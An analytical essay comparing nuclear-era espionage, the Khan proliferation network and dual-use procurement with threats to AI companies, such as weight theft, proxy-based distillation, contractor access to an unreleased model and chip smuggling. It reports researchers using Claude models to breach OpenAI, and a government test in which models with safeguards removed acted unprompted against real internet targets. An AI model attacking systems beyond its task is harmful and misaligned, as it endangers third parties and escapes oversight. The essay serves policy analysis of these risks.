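The objection does less to show that Anthropic is safe from states, because the company had already conceded the main point. In its August 2026 risk report, as Faisal describes it, Anthropic wrote that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It put two kinds of attacker "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and states that string together new zero-day flaws, which the software's makers do not yet know about. Fuchs and Hall would both have counted as sophisticated insiders.

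The report added that no frontier developer meets the necessary standard and that Anthropic was investing heavily to reach it. Anthropic's statement about itself deserves more weight than its statement about other developers, since it has no more access to their systems than RAND had to Anthropic's. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi (2026) credited the company with voluntarily disclosing a good deal, some of it alarming.

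The models these defences protect keep getting more valuable. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) noted that the same report revealed that Anthropic had built a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. A state that stole such a model would have one that customers cannot buy because it is unreleased.

States also have a newer motive for stealing from AI companies, which is to break encryption. On 2 December the US National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the American government, warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Faisal points out that an adversary who stole those discoveries could in theory read large amounts of sensitive Western data. An intelligence service would want that access for its own work, whatever it thought of AI.

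Nobody has publicly shown that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. Perhaps no state has seriously tried, or perhaps the defences are better than the ratings suggest. A theft may also have happened without becoming public, just as Soviet spying at Los Alamos was still not publicly known in 1948.

The clearest publicly known case so far of a state operation reaching one of these companies was probably accidental. On 31 March 2026, attackers believed to be linked to North Korea tampered with Axios, a free software component that many developers use. An automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran the altered version, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI IDs Security Issue Involving Third-Party Tool* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had compromised its systems or intellectual property.

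In May, a similar attack on another shared component affected two OpenAI employees' devices. This time the attackers took a limited number of credentials from code repositories (ARY News, *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library*, 2026), and OpenAI again found no loss of intellectual property.

Both attacks used tampered components that reached OpenAI as one of many users, so neither looks like an intelligence service's attempt to steal OpenAI's secrets in particular. But both gained some access to OpenAI's systems, and an attacker targeting the company could have tried to extend that access.

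### The Hacktron break-in

CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes a more deliberate intrusion by people who meant no harm. Three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI in an effort that began on 23 July 2026. They reported the flaws they found through OpenAI's bounty programme, which pays outsiders for such reports, and published their account in September.

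Researchers took control of an OpenAI employee's account by combining a weakness in the outside software that ran the company's public help forum with one in its own sign-in system. Through the account, they reached the private repository that holds OpenAI's source code. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) puts the time from investigating the first flaw to reaching the repository at under 72 hours. To prove they had access, the researchers had the account propose a harmless change to the code. OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after their first report and paid them $6,500.

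The cybersecurity researchers who breached OpenAI with help from Anthropic's Claude stopped without examining the source code, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). The article mentions no access to model weights. Because the researchers stopped, nobody outside OpenAI knows how much further they could have gone. The breach does not show that OpenAI's weights were poorly protected, because a company can keep its weights on separate servers.

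The exposure is much more serious for algorithmic insights, because The Express Tribune describes this repository as containing the core code for all of OpenAI's AI systems. Fuchs needed a job in the theoretical division to see work of comparable importance, whereas the Hacktron researchers came within reach of the repository in three days, from another continent and without an insider's help.

### AI as part of the attack

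Bradbury reports that Claude Opus 4.8, a commercial model from Anthropic, found the flaw in the forum software for Hacktron's researchers but could not reliably exploit it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, the researchers used it to produce a working attack overnight, though the defences had not changed in the meantime.

Models can also act with much less human direction. In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models for the British government, ran one challenge 122 times on several models, including Claude Mythos 5. The institute had removed the usual safeguards and deliberately given the models internet access. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), models acted on their own against real targets on the internet in ten of the runs, taking 19 distinct actions. Anthropic was still investigating when it published its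 August report and had not yet reviewed the transcripts.

Those counts are evidence that a model without safeguards will sometimes attack real systems unprompted. They do not show how often such an attack would succeed against a well-defended company.

The Hacktron break-in is better evidence of how small an attacking team can now be. Three people working for three days are nearer to RAND's second class of attacker, one capable professional with several weeks to spend, than to a state agency. If models can do much of the work that used to require a larger team, a criminal gang might mount an operation that in 2024 would have taken a state. A company's security level could then become out of date because the attackers it was meant to stop have improved, even if nothing at the company has changed.

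Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) similarly concludes, from misuse of the company's models between December 2025 and August 2026, that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. The security specialist ekr also judges in *AI security policy* (2026) that attackers currently have the advantage, even though defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws.

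How much the number of capable attackers has grown depends partly on who can use the strongest models without restrictions. All the malicious activity in Anthropic's report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found none on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards against harmful cyber work. This is some evidence that the safeguards work, though Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

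A thief who stole the weights of such a model could run it without the safeguards and would then have a better tool for the next theft, whereas enriched uranium doesn't help anyone break into another enrichment plant.

Smaller states probably gain the most. The Soviet Union could draw on committed communists in Britain and America, and on officers under diplomatic cover to manage them. Few governments had such resources in the 1940s, and few have them now, but many more can pay for computing time and a small team. Investigators would also find it harder to tell who was responsible, because a very skilful intrusion would no longer narrow the suspects to a handful of governments.

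### Stealing without a recruited source

The Soviet service needed a person at Los Alamos because the secrets were on paper and in people's heads, inside a guarded site in the desert. Every handover meant that someone had to travel and meet someone else. An AI company's secrets sit on computers that employees use every day, many of them connected to the internet. A state can try to reach them from its own territory without knowing the name of a single employee. (The nearest wartime equivalent was on the American side: the Venona codebreakers took Soviet secrets from intercepted telegrams.)

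Remote attackers also lose less when they are caught. Fuchs's confession helped lead the FBI to Gold, and through Gold it found Greenglass and the Rosenbergs. The United States executed the Rosenbergs in 1953. A company that discovers a remote intruder closes the opening, but there is usually nobody to arrest and get a confession from, and the same team can try again at that company or another one.

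An intruder who steals source code remotely does not get the staff's tacit knowledge. Fuchs understood what he was passing on and could answer Kurchatov's questions, whereas the intruder has to work out which parts of the code matter and why the engineers wrote them as they did. For weights, the size of the file is an obstacle to remote thieves, as it is to insiders.

Recruited sources will probably remain useful to a state, often alongside intrusion. An employee could explain stolen code or supply access that a remote team lacks. A state has an advantage in recruiting over a gang with the same software because it can offer money, threaten relatives at home and wait for years.

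The Soviet service wanted several spies partly because it could not easily tell a true account of the bomb from a planted one without spending a great deal to test it. This reason largely does not apply to weights, because a thief can run the stolen model and see within hours how capable it is, although a hidden flaw planted in it could be much harder to find. Stolen insights fall somewhere in between. The thief can test some of them in a small training run, but others show their value only at a scale that costs millions, and for those a second source would still be worth having.

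Detection may be the hardest part for a company to manage alone. The United States found Fuchs by reading a foreign service's messages, but a company can watch only its own network. Early in 2023, someone broke into OpenAI. The company told its employees and board that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, according to Digital Trends, citing The New York Times. OpenAI reasoned that the intruder had taken no customer or partner data, and it believed the person was acting alone, with no ties to a foreign power.

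OpenAI may well have been right, but the FBI was better placed to check because it could compare the intrusion with others and with what American intelligence knew about foreign services. MI5 also had seemingly good reasons to leave Fuchs at Harwell, until it learned what was in the telegrams.

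## Intermediaries who passed on technology and access

The Soviet Union had the scientists and factories to turn its spies' reports into a bomb. Libya had few of either when it set out to enrich uranium in the 1990s. It ordered a complete centrifuge plant from the Khan network, which arranged for workshops in several countries to make the parts.

The people who filled that order were intermediaries, who pass a secret from the thief to the end user. Khan played all three roles at different times, but most members of his network only passed things on, and some did not know what they were passing.

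### How a buying network began to sell

Khan set up the network in the 1970s to buy for Pakistan, whose own industry was too weak to build centrifuges. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) describes how he came to rely on foreign businessmen and experts, especially in Europe. By the late 1980s he had a company in Dubai and experienced suppliers who wanted more work. He soon had surplus centrifuges to sell as well, because Pakistan replaced its first type with a better one.

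Iran became Khan's first major customer in 1987, when it received centrifuge designs and some sample machines. In 1994 and 1995 Khan had two containers of older centrifuges sent there. Albright and Hinderstein report in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that the early shipments included about 500 machines, some retired from Pakistan's programme and others made under contract. Together, the machines could have produced each year only about a quarter of the enriched uranium needed for one bomb. By its own account, Iran held 13 official meetings with the network between 1994 and 1999.

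Iraq was more suspicious. In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, its intelligence service recorded an offer from a man who said he represented Khan. He promised a bomb design, help with enrichment, and materials from Western Europe bought through the Dubai company. Iraq's nuclear officials thought the offer might be a trap, since Pakistan was an American ally, and asked for a sample. They later told United Nations inspectors that none had arrived. An illegal seller has to win a customer's trust without contracts or courts, and Khan's reputation was not yet enough to win Iraq's.

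Libya placed the largest order. In 1997 it bought 20 assembled centrifuges of the older type, and Khan sold it another 200. It then ordered 10,000 of the newer type, each with roughly a hundred different components, or about a million parts in all. Pakistan's surplus could not fill the order, so the network moved into manufacturing. The network also sold Libya equipment for a workshop that would make more centrifuges, and documents describing a nuclear weapon. When Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, it had received many parts of the newer machines but could not assemble a complete one.

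Much less is known about North Korea. Albright and Hinderstein think it received at least centrifuge designs, a few sample machines and a list of possible suppliers. North Korea denied having a centrifuge programme.

Before Khan, a government that wanted nuclear technology had to buy pieces from separate middlemen and make them work together. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* (2005) calls his network a "one-stop shop" that sold parts along with technical advice and customer support. His government laboratory reportedly printed colour brochures for arms fairs.

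### Tahir and the factory in Malaysia

B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai, was the network's main organiser and managed its money. He arranged production and shipping, while others supplied the technical knowledge. Early findings in Libya pointed to about half a dozen main workshops in Africa, Asia and the Middle East, each making parts suited to its equipment. The workshops imported the metal or machinery they needed and sent the finished parts to Dubai, where other members repackaged them for Libya.

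The best-known workshop belonged to Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a Malaysian company in an oil and gas group. It made about 15 per cent of the components meant for Libya. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the group confirmed SCOPE had sent four shipments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003, for $3.4 million. The group said it had not known the parts were going to Libya, and pointed out that centrifuges have ordinary uses such as water treatment.

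Malaysian police accepted that SCOPE's owners seemed unaware of what the network was doing. That account is plausible, though it calls for some caution because the group's largest shareholder was the prime minister's son. SCOPE made only some of the parts, and the police said that Urs Tinner, the son of a Swiss supplier, oversaw the work. The factory could follow his instructions without understanding the whole machine.

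Other suppliers knew more. Johan Meyer, whose South African company Tradefin made equipment for feeding uranium gas into the centrifuges, admitted to prosecutors that he knew the equipment was for an enrichment plant. Tahir could use both kinds of supplier because he needed workshops only to make parts that met the specification.

### What Pakistan's government knew

Khan confessed in February 2004 to selling nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and said that he had acted alone. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him a day later and denied that the government had been involved. Musharraf said that the bomb programme had needed "total autonomy" and secrecy to succeed, so its scientists had moved around without supervision.

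Many experts did not believe this. Paul Leventhal, founding president of the Nuclear Control Institute, told the Council on Foreign Relations that it "borders on the incredible that the military leadership did not know." The army was very powerful in Pakistan, and the machines Khan sold to Iran had belonged to a state programme.

The Pakistani government may have known about or approved sales to some customers and not others. Albright and Hinderstein think it is more likely to have done so for the sale to North Korea than for any other. North Koreans visited Khan's laboratory until at least 2001, and one expert said that Pakistan got ballistic missile technology in exchange. The government said the visits concerned conventional weapons. If there was an exchange, the state gained from it directly. For the Libyan order, workshops outside Pakistan made most of the goods and Khan's associates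 took the profits, so officials in Islamabad had less chance to notice and less to gain.

Pakistan's government also had reasons not to look closely at Khan's activities. He ran the programme that made the country's weapons uranium, and the government feared that moving against him would disrupt it. Most Pakistanis considered him a national hero. After his arrest, Pakistan let the International Atomic Energy Agency send him written questions but did not let its inspectors interview him, so his claim to have acted alone went largely untested.

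### Why the network was hard to stop

When a single company supplies a secret weapons programme, its government can investigate it and refuse its exports. The Khan network spanned several countries, so each government could see only part of it. Malaysian officials could see an engineering order, and officials in Dubai could see what looked like a routine shipment through a free-trade zone. In some cases, prosecutors did not know what investigators abroad had already learned about citizens of the prosecutors' own country.

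The network also looked for places with capable factories but little knowledge of nuclear technology, or with weak export laws. Malaysia did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export controls. South Africa and Turkey were members, which helped the network because other members sent goods to companies there with almost no checks on how the goods would be used.

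Tradefin tried and failed to make one of the most demanding centrifuge parts, but that did not end the business either, because work on the rest of the Libyan order continued elsewhere.

Western intelligence agencies suspected by the early 1990s that Pakistan was helping Iran, and inspectors found the Iraqi memo about Khan's offer in 1995. By 2000, American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network. When the United States raised the matter, Pakistan usually denied it, and the Americans were unwilling or unable to show enough evidence to change Pakistan's position.

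Running a one-stop shop required central organisation, which made Khan's network a better seller than its predecessors but also easier to unravel. Khan had the authority and the designs, and Tahir knew the suppliers and the payments. After centrifuge parts were seized from the BBC China in October 2003 and Libya decided to cooperate, investigators could trace the network from a few central people to workshops on several continents.

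### The American advisory on distillation

AI companies also have intermediaries, but they mostly pass on the use of a model rather than its weights. A developer can keep the weights on guarded servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests and receive the model's output. Someone who collects enough output can use it to train another model. This technique, called distillation, copies some of the first model's abilities without its weights.

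In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using Claude through services that resell access, and Fortune (2026) reported that one group of resellers had run tens of thousands of accounts at once. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a White House warning that April about a wider effort to extract abilities from American models.

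The fullest accusation came on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). (CISA is the American government's civilian cybersecurity agency.) The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, over millions of exchanges, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it.

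According to the agencies, some of the requests went through cloud companies and aggregators, which offer many developers' models through one connection. Others went through a grey market of proxies known in China as "transfer stations", which forward requests from customers the American developers refuse to serve. The agencies say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. They also dispute DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million, saying it leaves out the value of the distilled data.

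Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone could download from OpenAI without using a grey market. These errors are a reason not to rely too heavily on the lists, but they do not undermine the main accusation, which matches what Anthropic had reported from its own records.

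### China's reply

The Chinese government rejected the accusation before and after the advisory appeared. In July, when American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said that the officials had no evidence and were applying a double standard, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). In September the ministry called the advisory groundless and distillation "a common practice", and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Associated Press, 2026).

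Part of this reply is hard to dispute. The advisory itself describes distillation as legitimate and useful, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The issue has also divided American technology companies, according to Caixin Global (2026). The charge of a double standard also has some force. Fortune pointed out that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries.

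An article from Fudan University in Shanghai goes further, interpreting the American position as an attempt to keep access to advanced AI, and the competition around it, in line with American interests.

But the ministry's answer does not address how the companies got access. A developer needs nobody else's permission to distil its own model, whereas the six companies are accused of using proxies to obtain output that the seller had refused them. Doing so breaks the seller's terms of use, even if the training method is ordinary. It is less clear whether it is also theft, since nobody took a file from Anthropic's servers and in many cases somebody along the chain had paid for the answers.

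### Resellers who do not know their customers

Qian argues in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that Anthropic and the White House both misread the market for transfer stations when they described these proxies as something a few laboratories had built for distillation. The customers include students, professors, hobbyists and ordinary programmers. They want Claude because it is good at their work, and they use transfer stations because Anthropic does not sell it in China and a station may charge as little as a tenth of the official price.

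The trade is fairly open. According to The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, an occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing's university district said six of its roughly 30 tenants were selling access to Claude and similar products. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) describes the market growing rapidly despite the official block.

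Qian divides the market into suppliers who obtain accounts, transfer stations that forward requests, and customers, some of whom resell what they buy. Almost nobody runs the whole chain, and most participants never deal with each other directly, which is an important difference from the Khan network. When Anthropic closes a set of accounts, somebody else can have a replacement working within hours, and the market has no equivalent of Tahir whose arrest would expose the other participants.

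A transfer station may sell to a student and to an employee of an AI laboratory on the same day without knowing which is which. SCOPE's owners said something similar about their parts, but a transfer station could find out more than SCOPE could, because every request and answer passes through its server. It has little reason to check, since it earns the same either way and many of its customers use it to avoid questions. Anthropic has a strong reason to identify those customers, but it sees the transfer station's connection, not the person using it.

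Such a reseller is still an intermediary, just as SCOPE was. Its ignorance may reduce its blame, but the laboratory gets the same output.

Distillation is harder to trace if the reseller keeps Claude's answers and sells them. Chinese developers told Qian that some transfer stations make their real profit by selling records of customers' questions and Claude's replies, which would make good training data. Qian could not verify how common this is or who the buyers are, though collections of Claude's output with no clear source do circulate online. A laboratory that bought such records could distill Claude without sending it a request. The programmer who paid for coding help would have unknowingly supplied the material, and nothing in Anthropic's records would point to the laboratory.

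Buyers in this market have reason to be as wary as the Iraqis were. Qian reports that German researchers audited 17 proxies and found that many substituted other models for the ones they advertised. On one medical test, a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37 per cent, while Google's official service scored about 84 per cent. A laboratory that trained on such output would be copying the wrong model. The risk of substitution probably gives serious distillers a reason to use better suppliers, but it does little to protect the developers.

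The advisory recommends that developers, cloud companies and aggregators share what they know, so that they can recognise one campaign spread across many accounts. This addresses the weakness Khan exploited, since each government had a different piece of the evidence. It should help with aggregators that want to keep their contracts with American developers, but transfer stations have no such contracts and so lack this reason to cooperate.

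### A contractor's access to Mythos

An intermediary can also be much closer to the developer. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would let a limited number of companies test Mythos, a model it considered capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a few people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents it had seen.

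One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group combined that person's access with information about Anthropic's practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments." Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) reports that the group had used Mythos regularly since the announcement, though not for cybersecurity.

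If the report is accurate, the contractor was an insider who became an intermediary by sharing access with people who had none. Khan and Schaab had also worked for contractors. Anthropic could choose which companies tested Mythos, but it depended on those companies and its other suppliers to control their own staff.

The forum members could use the model, but nothing in the reports suggests that they copied its weights. A developer can switch off that kind of access, a remedy Pakistan did not have once its centrifuges had reached Iran. Anthropic later withdrew its Mythos-class models from customers around the world after an American export control order, according to iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*.

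### What it would take to trade weights

AI intermediaries today mostly sell access and outputs, partly because nobody is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights for them to sell. Demand for stolen weights is probably limited too. A programmer who can use Claude at a tenth of the official price has no reason to buy a stolen copy and pay for the computers to run it. Even a laboratory may find it cheaper to buy the outputs it wants.

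Both conditions could change. Cloud companies already run some developers' models in their own data centres, and each additional company that holds copies puts more people in the position of the Mythos contractor with weights within reach. Demand would grow if developers closed the grey market or kept their best models off the market altogether. A government that could no longer rent the most capable model might then pay a great deal for its weights. Better control of access would therefore make guarding the weights more important.

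Anyone who bought a file of model weights could copy it and undercut the seller the next day. Khan did not have this problem with his surplus centrifuges, because Libya could not turn one machine into a thousand. A seller of weights might therefore do better to keep the file and charge people to use the model. To customers, this service would look much like a transfer station, but the developer could not cut it off by closing an account.

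## Buying dual-use goods for a hidden purpose

The Khan network had to find workshops that would make centrifuge parts for Libya. But in the 1970s, when Khan was still buying for Pakistan, European companies supplied much of what he needed from their normal product lines, such as valves, steel tubes and electrical equipment of the kinds ordinary factories use.

In this kind of dual-use procurement, the buyer conceals only what the goods are for. The sale is often lawful, and the invoice may describe the goods correctly.

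### What Pakistan bought in Europe

Pakistan sent agents to its embassies to buy parts and equipment for a centrifuge plant, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The sellers were mostly ordinary engineering firms. One Swiss company supplied vacuum valves, and another built equipment for handling uranium gas. A Dutch maker of car transmissions supplied about 6,500 steel tubes. A British subsidiary of the American company Emerson Electric sold inverters, which control the speed of electric motors.

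Several governments looked at these orders and found no legal grounds to stop them. In 1974 exporting countries had published a list covering equipment "especially designed or prepared" for enriching uranium. Swiss officials checked the valves against this list and found that it covered centrifuge units but did not mention valves. Dutch officials advised the tube maker not to go ahead, but the law did not require a licence. The buyers said the inverters were for a textile mill, which was believable because textile mills use them.

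The inverter order became public in July 1978, when Frank Allaun, a Labour member of Parliament, asked the British government about it. Britain soon placed export controls on inverters and stopped a second order, but the first had already left. The following March, a German television programme revealed Khan's part in the wider effort. By then, Pakistan had been buying for more than three years.

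In 1999 Khan told the Egyptian newspaper Al-Ahram that his programme had relied mainly on companies in other countries, including Japan and Singapore, to buy equipment and pass it on. The companies charged 15 to 25 per cent on top of the original price, according to exportcontrols.info, a website about illicit nuclear trade.

### How Iraq bought the sellers

Iraq used buying agents too, but in the late 1980s it also secretly bought some of its suppliers. In July 1987 an Iraqi trading company took a half share in H+H Metalform, a German firm whose financial problems had discouraged it from accepting a large Iraqi contract. Later that year an Iraqi-controlled British company was set up to acquire Matrix Churchill, a leading British maker of machine tools.

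The network said it was buying for civilian industry, which needed rebuilding because of the war with Iran. Some British officials knew otherwise, because a 1987 intelligence assessment had concluded that Iraq meant to make munitions with the machinery, and a senior Matrix Churchill official was passing information to British intelligence. A gap in the rules was therefore only part of the problem in Britain. According to exportcontrols.info, many European companies and governments were willing to turn a blind eye.

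Iraq got the maraging steel for its centrifuges with less effort. This very strong alloy is also used in aircraft parts and transmission shafts. In 1988 a Pakistani middleman in Britain agreed to supply Iraq with 100 tonnes and placed an order with the Austrian steelmaker Boehler. Austrian law did not require a licence, so neither party faced prosecution, although both seem to have disguised the shipment as "tool steel". According to a former United Nations inspector, Boehler thought the middleman was acting for Pakistan, which would mean it suspected the buyer's purpose but was wrong about the country.

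Western analysts tracked Iraq's agents and suspected a centrifuge programme, but they learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors gained the power to search. German prosecutors discovered the Iraqi stake in H+H by accident in the early 1990s.

Britain did block one Iraqi plan before the war. In 1989 a company applied for public money to make aircraft components at a factory in Northern Ireland. The government refused after learning that an Iraqi-controlled firm was a shareholder, because it believed Iraq wanted the plant's expertise for missiles. The application had described a respectable civilian business, and only the owners' identity gave officials a reason to doubt it.

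### Why lists of finished machines failed

An export control list that covers only complete centrifuges stops a state from buying them whole, but Pakistan wanted to build its own from the drawings Khan had brought home. His buyers could order each part from a company that made something similar for other customers, and assemble the machines at Kahuta. The list did not cover these exports because the centrifuges were completed only after the parts reached Pakistan.

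Each seller could truthfully say it had sold a valve or a tube, and each government saw only its own part of the trade, as with the later Libyan order.

Listing the parts would have been the obvious solution, but a rule that covered every vacuum valve would have burdened whole industries with licensing requirements to catch a few suspicious orders. A narrower rule would have needed a precise description of the parts that mattered, and publishing it would have shown other governments what to buy.

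Pakistan's buyers needed the drawings Khan had stolen to know which tubes to order, and Pakistan could not have built what the drawings showed without those tubes.

### From centrifuge parts to AI chips

The parts of an AI system that come from suppliers are the chips, mostly designed by Nvidia, that train and run models, whereas nobody can buy a frontier model's weights in pieces and assemble them. The chips are dual-use goods, since the same chip can serve a hospital, a chatbot or a military laboratory.

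The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and the controls cover the finished chips. A buyer can't evade them by purchasing components, as Pakistan did with nuclear export controls, because turning components into a working Nvidia chip takes factories that very few countries have. Smugglers therefore have to obtain finished chips and hide where they are going. Their methods resemble Khan's use of buyers in Japan and Singapore more than his purchases of valves.

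Chip smugglers also charge a higher markup than Khan's network did. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public study of chip smuggling, notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Khan's offshore companies added at most a quarter to the price. The figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that the controls do make chips harder to get.

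### The American prosecutions

In August 2025, the Justice Department charged two people with using ALX Solutions, a small company in California, to export chips to China without a licence. The department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a case against four defendants in Florida, and its *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes a case involving an alleged route through Thailand.

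In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a larger case in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. A Houston businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty. They and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They received more than $50 million from China to help pay for the exports.

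The largest case dates from March 2026. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a co-founder of an American server manufacturer and two other men arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say servers worth at least $510 million went on to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. They also say the group set out thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's auditors to count.

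The manufacturer is Super Micro Computer. One of the three defendants, contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October (AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The co-founder denies the charges (Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*). Federal authorities have since arrested the owner of a California technology company over another $300 million of servers (Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

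### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power, and roughly as much as the American developer xAI had at the time.

Epoch reached this figure in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, which came to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents, and scaled up the total to account for undetected cases. It also estimated sales on China's grey market from the number of dealers and the size of their orders. The two methods gave central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000.

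The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch assumed about a quarter, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud suggest similar rates, though nobody knows whether chip smugglers are caught as often as tax evaders. It allowed for anything from a tenth to four-fifths.

Other estimates are of similar size. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated the number for 2024 alone at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100 equivalents through 2025. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure and Epoch borrowed part of its method.

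Trade statistics offer a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A gap this large would fit smuggling on the scale prosecutors describe, although two countries' figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

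Two cases, Super Micro and a Singapore company called Megaspeed, account for about 90% of the computing power in Epoch's list of diverted shipments. The Megaspeed allegations are unproven, and excluding them would reduce the total computing power by nearly 40%.

### Megaspeed and Nvidia's account

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, writes that Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the American government's request and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia has since said that visits to more warehouses accounted for "substantially" all the chips, without saying how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

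Megaspeed's history would have given a careful seller reason to hesitate. McGuire (2026) recounts in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the company passed to a newly formed Singapore owner in November 2023, three weeks after Washington blocked sales to companies headquartered in China. Four days after the transfer, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, although it had no customers and no experience running data centres. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash.

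Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025, but the company imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips afterwards, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). McGuire suggests that some may have come from Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker, since the rules did not forbid selling chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that a CBS investigation also found Chinese-owned companies in America that had leased or sold chips on to Southeast Asia.

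On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He had long denied this, and NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls it his first public admission.

Nvidia says it complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*) but cannot control what happens to its chips after a sale. In the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), submitted to the committee, Huang wrote that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. He added that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and pointed to new tracking software and a new compliance chief.

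Huang's statement could be true even if all 50,000 chips went to China, because it concerns what Nvidia believed about its customers. SCOPE's owners in Malaysia gave much the same defence. But Nvidia was better placed to find out than they were, because it had certified Megaspeed itself and knew how much hardware Megaspeed was buying. Huang did not tell the senators how many chips Megaspeed had received, which McGuire considers the most important thing the hearing failed to establish.

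### Why stolen weights and smuggled chips reinforce each other

Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training it did. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model would need at least 25 of them, and somewhat more in practice to leave working space. Epoch counts 1,776 H100s in the Hao Global case, enough to run dozens of copies. Training a frontier model can take tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, and a cluster that size is much harder to assemble in secret.

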